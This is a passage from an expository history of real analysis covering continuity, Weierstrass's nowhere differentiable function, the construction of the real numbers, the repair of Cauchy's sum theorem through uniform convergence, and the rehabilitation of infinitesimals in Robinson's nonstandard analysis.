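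The theorem is false under Euler's meaning of the word. The function 1/x is given by a single formula and is negative at −1 and positive at 1, but it is never zero. Under the new definition it is not a counterexample, because it has no value at x = 0 and so is not continuous on the whole interval.

### Intermediate values without continuity

According to Russ, Bolzano had no example of a function that takes all intermediate values without being continuous. He usually gave examples when he had them, but gave none here. He seems to have rejected defining continuity by this property because the definition only described the geometric picture in words.

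The standard example is the function sin(1/x), with the value 0 at x = 0. It appears in Gaston Darboux's 1875 memoir on discontinuous functions in the Annales scientifiques de l'École Normale Supérieure. As x shrinks toward zero, 1/x grows without bound, and the sine swings between −1 and 1 infinitely often. The function equals 1 at about x = 0.637, 0.127, 0.071 and so on, at points as close to zero as we like, so it isn't continuous at zero, where its value is 0. But every interval that contains zero also contains complete swings, so the function takes every value between −1 and 1 there. On any other interval it is continuous, so it takes all intermediate values there too.

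If mathematicians had kept the rival definition, they would have had to give up some basic theorems. Let g(x) = −sin(1/x) for x ≠ 0, and let g(0) = 1. Like Darboux's example, g takes all intermediate values. When we add the two functions, the sines cancel, and the sum is 0 everywhere except at x = 0, where it is 1. The sum jumps from 0 to 1 without passing through 1/2, so by the rival definition, two continuous functions could have a discontinuous sum. This can't happen under the definition of Bolzano and Cauchy, because the sum of two limits is the limit of the sum.

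Darboux also proved that every derivative takes all intermediate values, even if it is not continuous. A mathematician who used "continuous" for both properties could not have stated this result. Suppose the derivative of f is negative at a and positive at b. Then f falls just after a and rises just before b, so it reaches its lowest value strictly between them, where its derivative is zero. For example, the function x² sin(1/x), with the value 0 at x = 0, has a derivative everywhere. The derivative is not continuous at zero, because it keeps swinging between values near −1 and 1 as x approaches zero, but it never skips a value.

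### One δ for the whole interval

Suppose we calculate the area of a square field from the length of its side, which we have measured to within 1 centimetre. If the side is 10 metres, the area is wrong by at most about 0.2 square metres. If the side is 1 kilometre, it can be wrong by about 20 square metres. In general

(x + h)² − x² = 2xh + h²

For any particular x, we can make the difference (x + h)² − x² = 2xh + h² as small as we like by choosing a small enough h. But no single choice of h works for every x, because 2xh grows with x. Mathematicians call a function uniformly continuous if, for every ε, a single δ works at every point. On the whole number line, x² is continuous but not uniformly continuous. It is uniformly continuous between 0 and 10, because x and x + h are both at most 10 there, so the difference is at most 20h in size and δ = ε/20 works throughout.

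*19th-century rigour in real analysis* (Hollings, 2020) points out that Cauchy defined continuity on an interval rather than at a point. His wording doesn't settle whether δ may vary with x. *Of Continuous and Discontinuous Functions. Geometric Representation of Continuous Functions* (Cates, 2019), a translation of one of Cauchy's lectures, notes that this imprecision causes trouble in his proofs of several later theorems. The ambiguity matters, for example, in his proof that every continuous function has an integral. To show that the sums of thin rectangles converge to one number, he needs rectangles so narrow that the function varies by less than ε across each. This requires one δ for the whole interval, which continuity at each point does not obviously provide.

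In 1872 Eduard Heine published a proof that a function continuous at every point of an interval is uniformly continuous on it, provided that the interval has finite length and includes both its endpoints. Cauchy had defined his integral for just such intervals, so his theorem that every continuous function has an integral was true, although his argument for it was incomplete. People could overlook the difference between the two kinds of continuity for so long because, on the intervals they mostly worked with, a function that has one always has the other.

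### Continuous curves without a slope

A function that has a derivative at a point is also continuous there. Most mathematicians assumed that a continuous function could lack a derivative only at special points, such as the corner of the V. In 1806 André-Marie Ampère published an attempted proof that derivatives exist except at isolated values of x.

In 1872 Weierstrass presented the Berlin Academy with a continuous function that has no derivative anywhere. One version of it is

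f(x) = cos(πx) + cos(13πx)/2 + cos(13²πx)/4 + …

Each wave is half as high and one-thirteenth as wide as the one before it. The heights shrink so fast that the waves after the first ten never add more than about 0.002 at any x. This rapid shrinking makes the sum continuous. But the waves also get steeper, since halving the height and dividing the width by 13 multiplies the slope by 6.5.

To show that f has no derivative at a given x, we number the waves from 0 and consider the nth. Because 13 is odd, there is a point at most 1.5/13ⁿ from x where the nth wave and all the finer ones reach a peak together, or all reach a trough. With a suitable choice of this point, these waves together contribute at least 0.66 × 6.5ⁿ to the size of the average slope of f between x and the point. All the earlier waves together can offset at most 0.58 × 6.5ⁿ of this, so the average slope has a size of at least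 0.08 × 6.5ⁿ, which for n = 10 is more than ten million. As n grows, the points move closer to x and the slopes grow without bound, so they have no limit.

According to the historian Jesper Lützen, whom MacTutor quotes, the function caused a sensation when Paul du Bois-Reymond published it in 1875. It contradicted Ampère's conclusion at every point of the line. It also fit poorly with the everyday idea that a continuous curve is one you can draw without lifting the pen, because nobody can draw this curve at all.

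### The missing numbers

The proofs of the intermediate value theorem still had a gap. Cauchy asserted without proof that his lower and upper ends approach a common limit. If fractions were the only numbers, the function x² − 2 would still satisfy the definition of continuity at every fraction, and it would be negative at 1 and positive at 2. But it would never be zero, because no fraction has the square 2. The theorem therefore depends on which numbers exist, and no improvement to the definition of a continuous function could have closed the gap.

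Cauchy also could not fill this gap by calling √2 the limit of 1, 1.4, 1.41, 1.414 and so on. He defined a limit as a fixed value that the other values approach, so √2 would already have to exist.

Bolzano had come closer to seeing what was missing. He based his proof on the theorem that if a property holds for all numbers below some number u, but not for all numbers, then there is a greatest U such that it holds for all numbers below U. Take a continuous function that is negative at a and positive at b, and let U be the greatest number such that the function is negative from a up to U. If the function were negative at U, then by continuity it would stay negative a little further, and U would not be the greatest such number. If it were positive at U, then by continuity it would also be positive just before U, where it is negative. So it is zero at U. Russ considers the proof that U exists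 perfectly sound if we grant the criterion for convergent series on which it rests. But Bolzano could not properly prove this criterion without a theory of the real numbers, which are the fractions together with numbers such as √2 and π.

Richard Dedekind and Georg Cantor each published such a theory in 1872. Dedekind considered ways of dividing all the fractions into a lower and an upper class, with every fraction in the lower class smaller than every fraction in the upper. If the upper class consists of 1/2 and every fraction above it, then 1/2 marks the boundary, but if it consists of the positive fractions whose square is more than 2, no fraction marks the boundary. Dedekind introduced a new number for every division that has no fraction at its boundary, which in this case is √2. He then proved that every such division of the enlarged set of numbers has a number from that set at its boundary.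 Bolzano's U marks the boundary of one of these divisions, so it exists.

Cantor started from sequences of fractions such as 1, 1.4, 1.41, 1.414, … whose terms eventually stay within any chosen distance of one another. We can check this without knowing whether the sequence has a limit. Cantor let every such sequence stand for a number, and two sequences stood for the same number if the difference between their corresponding terms tended to zero.

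The two methods produce the same numbers, although they look different. We can turn one of Dedekind's divisions into one of Cantor's sequences by taking the largest whole number in the lower class, then the largest number there with one decimal place, then with two, and so on. Conversely, one of Cantor's sequences divides the fractions into those that its terms eventually exceed by some fixed amount and all the rest. Sums, products and order also match.

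In *Continuity and Irrational Numbers*, Dedekind used "continuity" to mean that the number line has no gaps. This is separate from the idea that a function does not jump. The picture of an unbroken curve had combined the two properties, and the intermediate value theorem requires both.

### Hermite, Poincaré and the strange functions

Some leading French mathematicians of the time disliked the functions that the definition admitted. Charles Hermite wrote to Thomas Stieltjes in 1893 that he turned away in fright and horror from the lamentable plague of continuous functions without derivatives. Henri Poincaré complained in 1899 that people used to invent functions for some practical purpose, but the new ones were "invented on purpose to show that our ancestor's reasoning was at fault". He expected that nobody would ever get anything more out of them.

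Poincaré was partly thinking of teaching. If logic were a teacher's only guide, he wrote, lessons would have to begin with the weirdest functions. That was a fair point, but his remark was wrong as a forecast. In 1933 Raymond Paley, Norbert Wiener and Antoni Zygmund proved that in the standard mathematical model of Brownian motion (the jittery movement of tiny particles in a liquid), a particle's path almost certainly has no derivative at any moment.

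Mathematicians could have excluded Weierstrass's function by requiring continuous functions to have derivatives except at isolated points. But the proof of the intermediate value theorem does not need this condition. It applies to Weierstrass's function, which is 2 at x = 0 and −2 at x = 1 and, as the theorem guarantees, is zero in between, at x = 1/2. Anyone whose theorem needs a derivative can say "differentiable" without changing the definition of continuity.

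The extra condition would also have separated functions that belong together. If we stop Weierstrass's series after any number of waves, we get a smooth curve, and with ten waves the curve stays within about 0.002 of the complete function. In 1885 Weierstrass proved that for any continuous function on an interval that includes its endpoints, and for any error we allow, some polynomial stays within that error over the whole interval. The theorem also covers his function without derivatives.

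## Uniform convergence: how a disputed theorem was repaired

Weierstrass's nowhere differentiable function is the sum of an infinite series of continuous functions. In 1821 Cauchy had published a proof that any convergent series of this kind has a continuous sum. Abel found an exception in 1826, but another two decades passed before anyone explained what was wrong with the proof.

### The theorem of 1821

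The theorem, which historians call the sum theorem, appears in the *Cours d'analyse*. According to it, if the terms of a series are continuous functions of x near a particular value, and the series converges there, then its sum is also continuous near that value.

Cauchy split the sum into two parts, s(x) = sₙ(x) + rₙ(x), where sₙ(x) is the total of the first n terms and rₙ(x) is the remainder. He then increased x by an infinitely small amount. Because sₙ is a finite sum of continuous functions, it also changes by an infinitely small amount. In Hollings's summary, the change in the remainder becomes "insensible" when n is very large. Cauchy concluded that s also changes by an infinitely small amount.

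With a step of ordinary size h, the change in the sum is

s(x + h) − s(x) = [sₙ(x + h) − sₙ(x)] + rₙ(x + h) − rₙ(x)

This is below ε if the bracket and the two remainders are each below ε/3. nLab's *Cauchy sum theorem* shows where the argument fails on a modern reading. We have to choose n large enough to make rₙ(x + h) small, so n depends on h, but we also have to choose h small enough to make the bracket small, so h depends on n.

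Take the series

(1 − x) + (1 − x)x + (1 − x)x² + …

for x from 0 to 1. Its first n terms add up to 1 − xⁿ. If x is less than 1, the sum of the series is therefore 1, but at x = 1 every term is 0 and so is the sum. Suppose we try to prove that the sum is continuous at 1 anyway, and allow errors of 0.01. At x = 0.99 the remainder falls below 0.01 after 459 terms. But the total of those 459 terms stays within 0.01 of its value at x = 1 only if x is within about 0.00002 of 1. So we move to x = 0.99998, where the remainder is large again and we need about 230,000 terms. For that many terms we have to move closer still, and so on without end.

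### Abel's exception

The Norwegian mathematician Niels Henrik Abel admired Cauchy's book. In an 1826 memoir on the binomial series, he wrote that everyone who aimed at rigour in analysis must read it. Four pages later he added that the sum theorem seemed to him to admit exceptions, and gave the example

sin x − (sin 2x)/2 + (sin 3x)/3 − …

Between −π and π this series adds up to x/2. At x = π all the sines are zero, so the sum is 0. Just beyond π the sum is close to −π/2, because the sines repeat every 2π. The sum therefore jumps from near π/2 to near −π/2 at x = π, although every term is continuous and the series converges for every x. Replacing x with π − x in the series from Euler's letter to Goldbach gives this series. Hollings notes that Euler discussed it again in 1783 and Lacroix put it in a textbook in 1810, but that Abel probably found it in Fourier's work.

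Abel restricted himself to power series, such as 1 + x + x² + …, and proved separately that these have continuous sums wherever they converge. That was enough for the binomial series. But because he had not looked for the faulty step in Cauchy's proof, he could not tell which other arguments were sound. In the same memoir he claimed that if the coefficients of a power series are continuous functions of a second variable, the sum is continuous in that variable too. This claim is false, and his proof of it has the same gap as Cauchy's.

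Abel's doubts extended to other operations. In January 1826 he complained to his former teacher Bernt Holmboe that people treated infinite series as if they were finite. Where, he asked, had anyone proved that we can differentiate a series by differentiating each term? If we do this to his own example, whose sum is x/2, we get

1/2 = cos x − cos 2x + cos 3x − …

At x = 0 the right side is 1 − 1 + 1 − …, which has no sum.

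### Two decades of coexistence

In 1829 Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet proved that Fourier's series converge for a wide class of functions, many of which have jumps. His proof supplied a family of exceptions to Cauchy's theorem, but Cauchy did not respond for years, and nobody withdrew the theorem or repaired its proof until the late 1840s.

One reason is that mathematicians of the time were used to theorems with exceptions. Lagrange had allowed his power series to fail at isolated points, and Euler may have viewed the series he sent to Goldbach the same way. According to Hollings, Abel regarded Cauchy's argument as essentially correct and thought it failed only in anomalous situations. A mathematician who thinks a theorem holds "in general" can accept a counterexample without concluding that a step in the proof is wrong.

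The notation also made the problem hard to see. Cauchy wrote the remainder as rₙ, with no x in it, so readers had no cue to ask whether the necessary n depends on x. Viertel (2020), in *The development of the concept of uniform convergence in Karl Weierstrass's lectures*, credits Enno Dirksen with the first notation that showed the variable, in an 1829 criticism of Cauchy's theorem. People who worked mostly with power series had little reason to doubt the theorem, because it is true for power series. Some historians also suggest that Cauchy meant more by "convergent" than Abel did, and so saw no exception to his theorem.

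### Seidel and Stokes

Philipp Ludwig Seidel, a young mathematician in Munich, argued in *Note über eine Eigenschaft der Reihen, welche discontinuirliche Functionen darstellen* (a note on a property of series that represent discontinuous functions) that since Dirichlet's results contradict the theorem, its proof must rest on a hidden assumption. He added that the assumption is not hard to find once we know it exists. The philosopher Imre Lakatos later built a general theory of mathematical discovery around this kind of reasoning.

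Seidel chose a small error and asked, for each point near x, how many terms it takes for the remainder to fall below that error and stay there. If some fixed number of terms is enough for all the points close to x, we can use that number as n, and Cauchy's proof works. But the proof fails if the number of terms grows without bound as we approach x. So when a convergent series of continuous functions has a sum that jumps, the series converges "arbitrarily slowly" near the jump.

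Seidel also answered the objection that if the number of terms needed for a given accuracy grows without bound as we approach x, it must be infinite at x itself, so the series does not converge there. He replied that this assumes the number of terms varies continuously, which nobody had proved. In the series (1 − x) + (1 − x)x + …, an error of 0.01 requires 459 terms at x = 0.99 and 4,603 at x = 0.999, but at x = 1 the first term alone gives the exact sum. As Seidel put it, a discontinuity in the behaviour of the series produces the discontinuity in its sum. He pointed out that such a series would be of little use for calculating values close to a jump.

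In Cambridge, George Gabriel Stokes made the same discovery at about the same time. His paper, *On the Critical Values of the Sums of Periodic Series*, dates from 1847 and starts from the series that physicists used to solve problems about heat, electricity and the motion of fluids. Stokes described the difficulty as one about the order of two limits. In one of his examples, the first n terms add up to

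n/(n + 1) + 2nh/(nh + 1)

If h is 0, the second fraction is 0 and the series adds up to 1. If h is any positive number, the first fraction tends to 1 and the second to 2 as n grows, so the series adds up to 3. The sum therefore stays at 3 as h shrinks toward 0, although each term approaches the corresponding term of the series for h = 0. When h is one hundred-millionth, the second fraction is still only about 0.02 after a million terms.

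Stokes called the convergence "infinitely slow" if the number of terms needed for a given accuracy grows without bound as h approaches zero. He proved that the two limits can differ only if this happens. Both he and Seidel named this behaviour, but neither introduced a term for series that are free of it.

Emanuel Björling of Uppsala had published a proof of the sum theorem a year earlier, in 1846. He distinguished convergence "for every value of x" from convergence "for every given value of x", but whether this amounts to the modern distinction is disputed. *A new look at E.G. Björling and the Cauchy sum theorem* (Bråting 2007) translates the proof from Swedish and discusses his conditions using Grattan-Guinness's distinction between history (what an author was doing at the time) and heritage (what later mathematicians made of it).

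### Cauchy's version of 1853

Cauchy returned to the theorem in 1853 and remarked that it was easy to see how to modify the statement so that it no longer had exceptions. He now required that the sum of the terms from number n up to any later number "always" becomes infinitely small when n is infinitely large. To show what the condition excludes, he used the series

sin x + (sin 2x)/2 + (sin 3x)/3 + …

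whose sum jumps at x = 0. There every term is 0, but for small positive x the sum is close to π/2.

Cauchy looked at the remainder after n terms at the point x = 1/n, which moves toward 0 as n grows. There the remainder is

sin((n + 1)/n)/(n + 1) + sin((n + 2)/n)/(n + 2) + …

The kth term of the series is sin(k/n)/k. If we write t for k/n, this is the area of a rectangle of width 1/n and height (sin t)/t. The remainder is therefore close to the area under the curve (sin t)/t from t = 1 onward, counting the parts below the axis as negative. A larger n makes the rectangles thinner but leaves the curve and its starting point unchanged. The area is about 0.6247 (Cauchy printed 0.6244), and the remainder is about 0.583 for n = 10, 0.621 for n = 100 and 0.624 for n = 1000.

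At any fixed x, by contrast, the remainder shrinks to zero. At x = 0.1 it is 0.583 after ten terms and less than 0.01 after a thousand. But after a thousand terms the remainder at x = 0.001 is still 0.624. However many terms are added, the remainder is still most of the sum at some point near zero.

Bascelli, Blaszczyk and colleagues (2017), in *Cauchy's Infinitesimals, His Sum Theorem, and Foundational Paradigms*, mention a long-standing debate over whether Cauchy changed the hypothesis of his sum theorem in 1853 or only clarified it. They stress that he wrote of infinitely large n and infinitely small remainders, and that his 1853 paper never uses the "for every … there is …" wording of the modern definition.

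### The order of the quantifiers

In modern terms, a series converges pointwise on an interval if

for every ε > 0 and for every x, there is an N such that |rₙ(x)| < ε whenever n > N

and it converges uniformly if

for every ε > 0 there is an N such that, for every x, |rₙ(x)| < ε whenever n > N

Only the position of "for every x" has changed. In the second definition, a single N has to serve the whole interval.

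With uniform convergence, we can choose n before h. Given ε, we choose an n for which the remainder is below ε/3 at every point of the interval, including x + h, whatever h is. We then use the continuity of sₙ to choose a δ such that sₙ changes by less than ε/3 whenever |h| < δ. The change in the sum is then less than ε, so the sum is continuous. The proof still uses Cauchy's three parts, and uniform convergence only determines the order in which we make them small. nLab describes a later repair, which requires one δ that works for all the totals sₙ, so that h no longer depends on n.

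The definition also explains why the sum of Abel's exception is continuous between its jumps. Cauchy's series of sines converges uniformly on the interval from d to 2π − d for every small positive d, so by the repaired theorem its sum is continuous at every point between 0 and 2π. The sum jumps at 0 and 2π, so the convergence cannot be uniform on any interval around either point. The same reasoning applies to Abel's series, whose sum jumps at π, 3π and so on.

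### Weierstrass's lectures

Weierstrass arrived at uniform convergence separately. As far as Viertel knows, Weierstrass never referred to Cauchy's theorem or to the work of Seidel and Stokes. Historians often date his discovery to 1841, because a paper dated that year uses the term "uniformly convergent". But the paper first appeared in 1894, in his collected works, whose editors stated that they had revised most of the papers.

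Viertel compares the wording of Weierstrass's 1841 paper with the notes that Weierstrass's students took. The paper uses vertical bars for absolute value from its first page, but the bars do not appear in the notes until about 1870. One of the paper's two German words for "uniform" first appears in notes of 1870–71 and the other in notes of 1880–81. Weierstrass may still have had the idea of uniform convergence in 1841, as Viertel allows, but the paper's wording is poor evidence that he did.

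Weierstrass's teacher, Christoph Gudermann, had already described series as having "an overall equal rate of convergence". Gudermann never defined the phrase and drew no conclusion from it, and Viertel thinks Weierstrass took over the words but not necessarily a concept. The phrase had no fixed meaning. In an 1865 textbook, Reinhold Hoppe used almost the same expression for two different series that converge equally fast.

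The earliest firm evidence is from a course on differential calculus that Weierstrass gave at the Berlin Trade Institute in 1861. According to Hermann Schwarz's notes, Weierstrass required that the sum of the later terms become smaller than any given quantity, and that "the same n is to be taken for all values x". He used this condition to study when a series has a continuous sum and when it can be differentiated term by term. Moritz Pasch's notes from 1865 add a theorem on integration.

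Because Weierstrass published little of this himself, his ideas spread mainly through such notes, which were not always reliable. Ferdinand Rudio and Adolf Hurwitz attended the same course in 1878. Rudio wrote in his notes that a uniformly convergent series converges unconditionally, meaning that its terms can be added in any order without changing the sum. The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − … is a counterexample. Its terms do not depend on x, so it converges uniformly, but rearranging them can change the sum. Viertel did not find the claim in any other notes and suspects that Rudio misunderstood. Eduard Heine, a friend of Weierstrass, published a definition of uniform convergence in 1870 and, in a footnote, traced the concept back to Seidel.

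### Integrals and derivatives

If the remainder is smaller than ε everywhere on an interval of length L, then its integral over the interval is smaller than εL. So we can integrate a uniformly convergent series of continuous functions term by term, and we even get a bound on the error. For x between 0 and 1/2, the series 1 + x + x² + … converges uniformly to 1/(1 − x), because its remainder is nowhere larger than it is at x = 1/2. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1/2 gives

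ln 2 = 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/24 + 1/64 + …

where ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.693. After ten terms the error is less than 0.001.

Pointwise convergence isn't enough to justify integrating a series term by term. In one counterexample, the sum of the first n terms has a graph shaped like a tent. It rises from 0 at x = 0 to a height of n at x = 1/n, falls back to 0 at x = 2/n and stays there. Any x above 0 lies outside the tent once n is large enough, so the sums tend to 0 at every point. But each tent has a base of 2/n and a height of n, so its area is always 1. Summing the series and then integrating gives 0, while integrating term by term gives 1.

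Stokes understood the problem for continuity but did not see that it also affects integrals. Earlier in the same paper, he argued that we may differentiate a series term by term if both the series and the series of its derivatives converge. He considered this evident because he thought a convergent series can always be integrated term by term.

Weierstrass's theorem of 1861 answered the question Abel had put to Holmboe. If a series and the series of its derivatives both converge uniformly, and the terms of both are continuous, then the derivative of the sum is the sum of the derivatives. The proof is short once we can integrate term by term. Integrating the series of derivatives gives the original series, apart from a constant, so differentiating the original sum gives the sum of the derivatives. Abel's example fails the condition because its series of derivatives doesn't even converge.

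A simple test can often establish uniform convergence. If each term of a series of functions is, at every x, no larger in size than the corresponding term of a convergent series of positive numbers, then the remainder of the series of numbers bounds the remainder of the series of functions for all x at once. The waves in Weierstrass's nowhere differentiable function have heights 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which add up to 2, so the series converges uniformly and its sum is continuous.

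### A condition stronger than necessary

Seidel had shown that a jump requires arbitrarily slow convergence. He left it open whether slow convergence could also occur without a jump. Stokes claimed that it could not, and he was wrong. Whittaker and Watson, in *Series of variable terms. Uniformity of convergence*, a section of their well-known textbook, construct a series whose remainders are essentially the functions

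nx/(1 + n²x²)

At x = 0 this is 0 for every n. At any other x it tends to 0 as n grows, because n² in the denominator outgrows n in the numerator. At x = 0.01, for example, it is 1/2 for n = 100 but less than 0.01 for n = 10,000. At x = 1/n, however, it is 1/2 for every n. The graph has a hump that moves toward 0 and gets narrower but never lower. So the convergence is not uniform on any interval that contains 0, but the sum of the series is still continuous.

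Uniform convergence is therefore sufficient for a continuous sum but not necessary. Hobson noted in *On Modes of Convergence of an Infinite Series of Functions* (1903) that Ulisse Dini had introduced a weaker sufficient condition. It requires that, for every ε, the remainder be below ε on the whole interval for arbitrarily large n, but not necessarily for every n from some point on. This is enough because the repaired proof uses a single n. Several of the definitions in Weierstrass's lectures, read literally, require only one such n. Dini's condition is not necessary either, because the moving hump violates it by being 1/2 high for every n.

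In the 1880s, Cesare Arzelà found a necessary and sufficient condition for a convergent series of continuous functions to have a continuous sum on an interval that includes its endpoints. For every ε and every N, there must be a finite set of integers n, all larger than N, such that at each x the remainder after n terms is below ε for at least one n in the set. For the moving hump and ε = 0.01, two values of n are enough. The remainder is below 0.01 for all x from 0 to 0.0001 when n = 100, and for all x from 0.0001 upward when n = 1,000,000. The proof of continuity still works because each of the finitely many partial sums has its own δ, and we can take the smallest.

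Arzelà's condition is thus exactly the hypothesis Cauchy's theorem needs, but uniform convergence remained the standard one. It is easier to check, and it also justifies term-by-term integration, which Arzelà's condition does not. The tents satisfy his condition because their limit, 0 everywhere, is continuous, but their areas do not tend to 0.

### Late readers

By 1891 uniform convergence had reached a provincial secondary school in West Prussia. Hossenfelder's *Über die Reihenfolge gewisser Grenzoperationen in der Integralrechnung*, published in a supplement to the school's annual report, discussed when we may exchange integration with another limit. He called uniform convergence decisive for all such questions and added that it had only recently entered analysis.

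Some eminent mathematicians still found uniform convergence hard to understand. In December 1892 Arthur Cayley, a Cambridge professor in his seventies, complained in *Note on Uniform Convergence* that the usual definition was "not easily intelligible". His example (also in *The collected mathematical papers of Arthur Cayley*) was the series (1 − x)(1 + x + x² + …). He described it as uniformly convergent up to but not including x = 1, with a breach of uniformity at x = 1.

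This is true of any interval that stops short of 1, such as 0 to 0.99. But on the whole range below 1 the convergence is not uniform, even if we leave out x = 1. The remainder after n terms is xⁿ, and for any n it is close to 1 when x is close enough to 1. After a thousand terms it is still about 0.905 at x = 0.9999.

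## Infinitesimals: rejected as incoherent, later made rigorous

Cauchy still used infinitely small quantities to state the condition that repaired his sum theorem in 1853, but Weierstrass's students could state it without them. By the end of the century most analysts had concluded that they could do without infinitesimals, nonzero quantities smaller in size than every positive ordinary number. Many also wrongly believed that the idea contradicted itself.

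### Why mathematicians gave them up

The real numbers of Dedekind and Cantor include no infinitesimals. Suppose d were a positive infinitesimal. Then d is smaller than 1/n for every whole number n, so all its multiples d, 2d, 3d, … stay below 1. The real numbers therefore divide into those that some multiple of d exceeds and those that none does. By Dedekind's theorem, there is a number U at the boundary. Since U − d lies below the boundary, some multiple nd exceeds it. But then (n + 1)d exceeds U, which is a contradiction because no multiple of d can lie above the boundary.

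This proves only that an infinitesimal can't be a real number. Another number system might still contain some, just as the real numbers contain √2 although the fractions do not. *A philosophical history of infinitesimals* (Kanovei, Katz and colleagues, 2026) quotes several people who went much further. Cantor compared infinitesimals to a cholera bacillus. Bertrand Russell called them "unnecessary, erroneous, and self-contradictory", at least as an explanation of continuity, and Carnap dismissed them as a pseudo-concept. In the 1920s Richard Courant told readers of his calculus textbook that they had a duty to avoid "every such hazy idea". He granted that Leibniz and his successors had found the right path despite the haziness, but he did not try to explain how.

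Some of the supposed contradictions came from ignoring a distinction Leibniz made. François Moigno, a nineteenth-century priest who considered himself a student of Cauchy, argued that a quantity smaller than any given one can't be divisible, because it would be larger than its own half. Bascelli and colleagues answer that an infinitesimal only has to be smaller than every "assignable" quantity, in Leibniz's word, such as 1/2 or 1/1000. Half of an infinitesimal is also an infinitesimal, so the original doesn't have to be smaller than its half.

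### Klein's test

The German mathematician Felix Klein took a more careful position. In 1908 he asked whether anyone could include infinitely small quantities in the foundations of the calculus and still satisfy modern standards of rigour. The chief problem, he wrote, would be to prove the mean value theorem, which states that for some number θ between 0 and 1,

f(x + h) − f(x) = h·f′(x + θh)

If a driver covers 100 kilometres in an hour, for example, the car's speed is exactly 100 kilometres per hour at some moment. Klein chose the mean value theorem as his test because it lets us use the derivative, which is defined at a single point, to estimate how much a function changes over an interval. In *What makes a theory of infinitesimals useful?*, Kanovei, Katz and colleagues (2018) interpret the test as also covering intervals of infinitesimal length.

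A system can be free of contradictions and still fail this test. Consider the fractions we can form from polynomials in a symbol d, such as (2 + d)/(1 − 3d²). Let one fraction count as larger than another if it is larger for all small enough positive values of d. Then d itself is positive but smaller than every positive real number. We can add, subtract, multiply and divide these fractions by the usual rules. But now apply the mean value theorem to x³ between 1 and 1 + d. The function grows by 3d + 3d² + d³, and its derivative is 3x², so the theorem requires a number c with

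c² = 1 + d + d²/3

No fraction in the system has this square. The obvious candidate, 1 + d/2, gives 1 + d + d²/4.

Mathematicians of Klein's time had built richer systems, including one by Tullio Levi-Civita. But *Infinite lotteries, spinners, and the applicability of hyperreals* (2020) reports that Levi-Civita's numbers satisfy only a restricted version of the test. Klein thought progress might be possible, but wrote that "none of the investigators have achieved anything positive".

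In 1928 Abraham Fraenkel, one of the founders of modern set theory, added a second requirement, a definition of the integral. He called the infinitesimal "a complete failure" on both counts. He wrote that a second Cantor might one day succeed, but he thought this improbable and out of reach.

### Robinson's number system

Abraham Robinson, a former student of Fraenkel's, met both requirements in a 1961 article and a 1966 book. He called his theory nonstandard analysis. Much of what he needed already existed. Edwin Hewitt had constructed a suitable number system, the hyperreal numbers, in 1948, and Jerzy Łoś had proved the main theorem about such systems in 1955.

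Like Cantor's real numbers, the hyperreals are built from sequences. In Cantor's construction, the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … represents 0 because its terms tend to 0. In the hyperreals, two sequences represent the same number only if they agree at "almost all" positions. No term of 1, 1/2, 1/3, … is 0, so the sequence represents a nonzero hyperreal. Its terms are positive and eventually fall below any given positive real number, so this hyperreal is a positive infinitesimal. Dividing 1 by it gives the hyperreal represented by 1, 2, 3, …, which is larger than every ordinary whole number.

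The difficulty is defining "almost all." All positions with finitely many exceptions must count, but the definition must also cover other cases. The sequences 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, … have the product 0, so by the usual rules of arithmetic one of them must equal 0. Either the odd positions or the even ones must therefore count as almost all. The construction requires a consistent decision of this kind for every set of positions. The proof that this is possible uses the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many choices without a rule for making them, and some mathematicians dislike relying on it. Kanovei and colleagues describe a newer theory, SPOT, that avoids the axiom by adding the word "standard" and three axioms to ordinary set theory. SPOT proves no new theorems about ordinary sets, so it can't contain a contradiction unless ordinary set theory already does.

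Łoś's theorem leads to what is now called the transfer principle: every first-order statement true of the real numbers is also true of the hyperreals. A statement is first-order if its phrases "for every" and "there is" refer to individual numbers and not to sets of numbers. For any particular function, the mean value theorem is such a statement, so it holds on every hyperreal interval, including infinitesimally short ones. For x³ between 1 and 1 + d, the missing number c now exists, because "every positive number has a square root" transfers too.

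Infinitesimals can also prove theorems without relying on an earlier proof by limits. The usual proof of the mean value theorem depends on the fact that a continuous function f on the interval from 0 to 1 has a largest value. To prove this, we divide the interval into H equal parts, where H is an infinite whole number. Any finite list of points includes one where f is at least as large as at all the others, and by transfer the same is true of these division points. Let c be the real number closest to that point. Every real x in the interval is infinitely close to some division point, and continuity guarantees that moving by an infinitesimal from a real number changes f only by an infinitesimal. So f(x) can't exceed f(c) by any positive real amount, and f(c) is the largest value. Adding up the areas of H thin rectangles and taking the closest real number gives the integral, as Fraenkel had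 asked.

The argument that rules out infinitesimals in the real numbers fails in the hyperreals because it relies on Dedekind's theorem, which concerns sets of numbers and does not transfer. If d is a positive infinitesimal and we divide the hyperreals into those smaller than some ordinary whole-number multiple of d and the rest, no hyperreal marks the boundary.

Fraenkel changed his mind about infinitesimals. In the 1966 edition of his set theory textbook he described an "unexpected" use of them, and in his memoirs he credited Robinson with saving their honour.

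### Differentiating x² again

Every hyperreal number that lies between two real numbers has exactly one real number infinitely close to it, called its standard part. To differentiate x² at a real number x, take any infinitesimal h other than zero:

((x + h)² − x²)/h = (2xh + h²)/h = 2x + h

The derivative is the standard part of this ratio, which is 2x. At x = 3, the ratio is 6 + h and the derivative is 6.

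Berkeley had objected that h is nonzero when we divide by it and zero when we drop it. In this definition h is never zero, so 2x + h never equals 2x. The derivative is 2x because that is the real number closest to 2x + h. The definition also requires every nonzero infinitesimal h to give the same answer. At the corner of the V-shaped function, the ratio is 1 when h is positive and −1 when h is negative, so the function has no derivative there.

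Leibniz had come fairly close to this. He wrote that he was using equality up to discarded terms, and Kanovei and colleagues see the standard part in his step from (2x + dx)/a to 2x/a. But discarding infinitely small terms is safe only with a rule about when to do it. In the calculation above, 2xh + h² is itself infinitely small, and if we discard it before dividing by h, the derivative of x² comes out as 0. In Robinson's system this is an identifiable mistake, because the standard part of a quotient is the quotient of the standard parts only if the denominator's standard part isn't zero. Bascelli and colleagues generally defend the early infinitesimalists, but they do not claim that even Johann Bernoulli, who used infinitesimals systematically, could separate the manipulations that always give true results from those that can give false ones.

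Russell was therefore wrong that infinitesimals are self-contradictory, but Courant was right to distrust the way people had used them. Klein's judgement has held up better than either of theirs. He named a theorem that a successful theory would have to prove and said, correctly in 1908, that nobody had yet proved it, which left open the possibility that somebody would. For every rejected idea that turns out to be coherent, there may be many that do not, so Robinson's success gives no reason to expect the same of the next one.

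### What Cauchy meant by "always"

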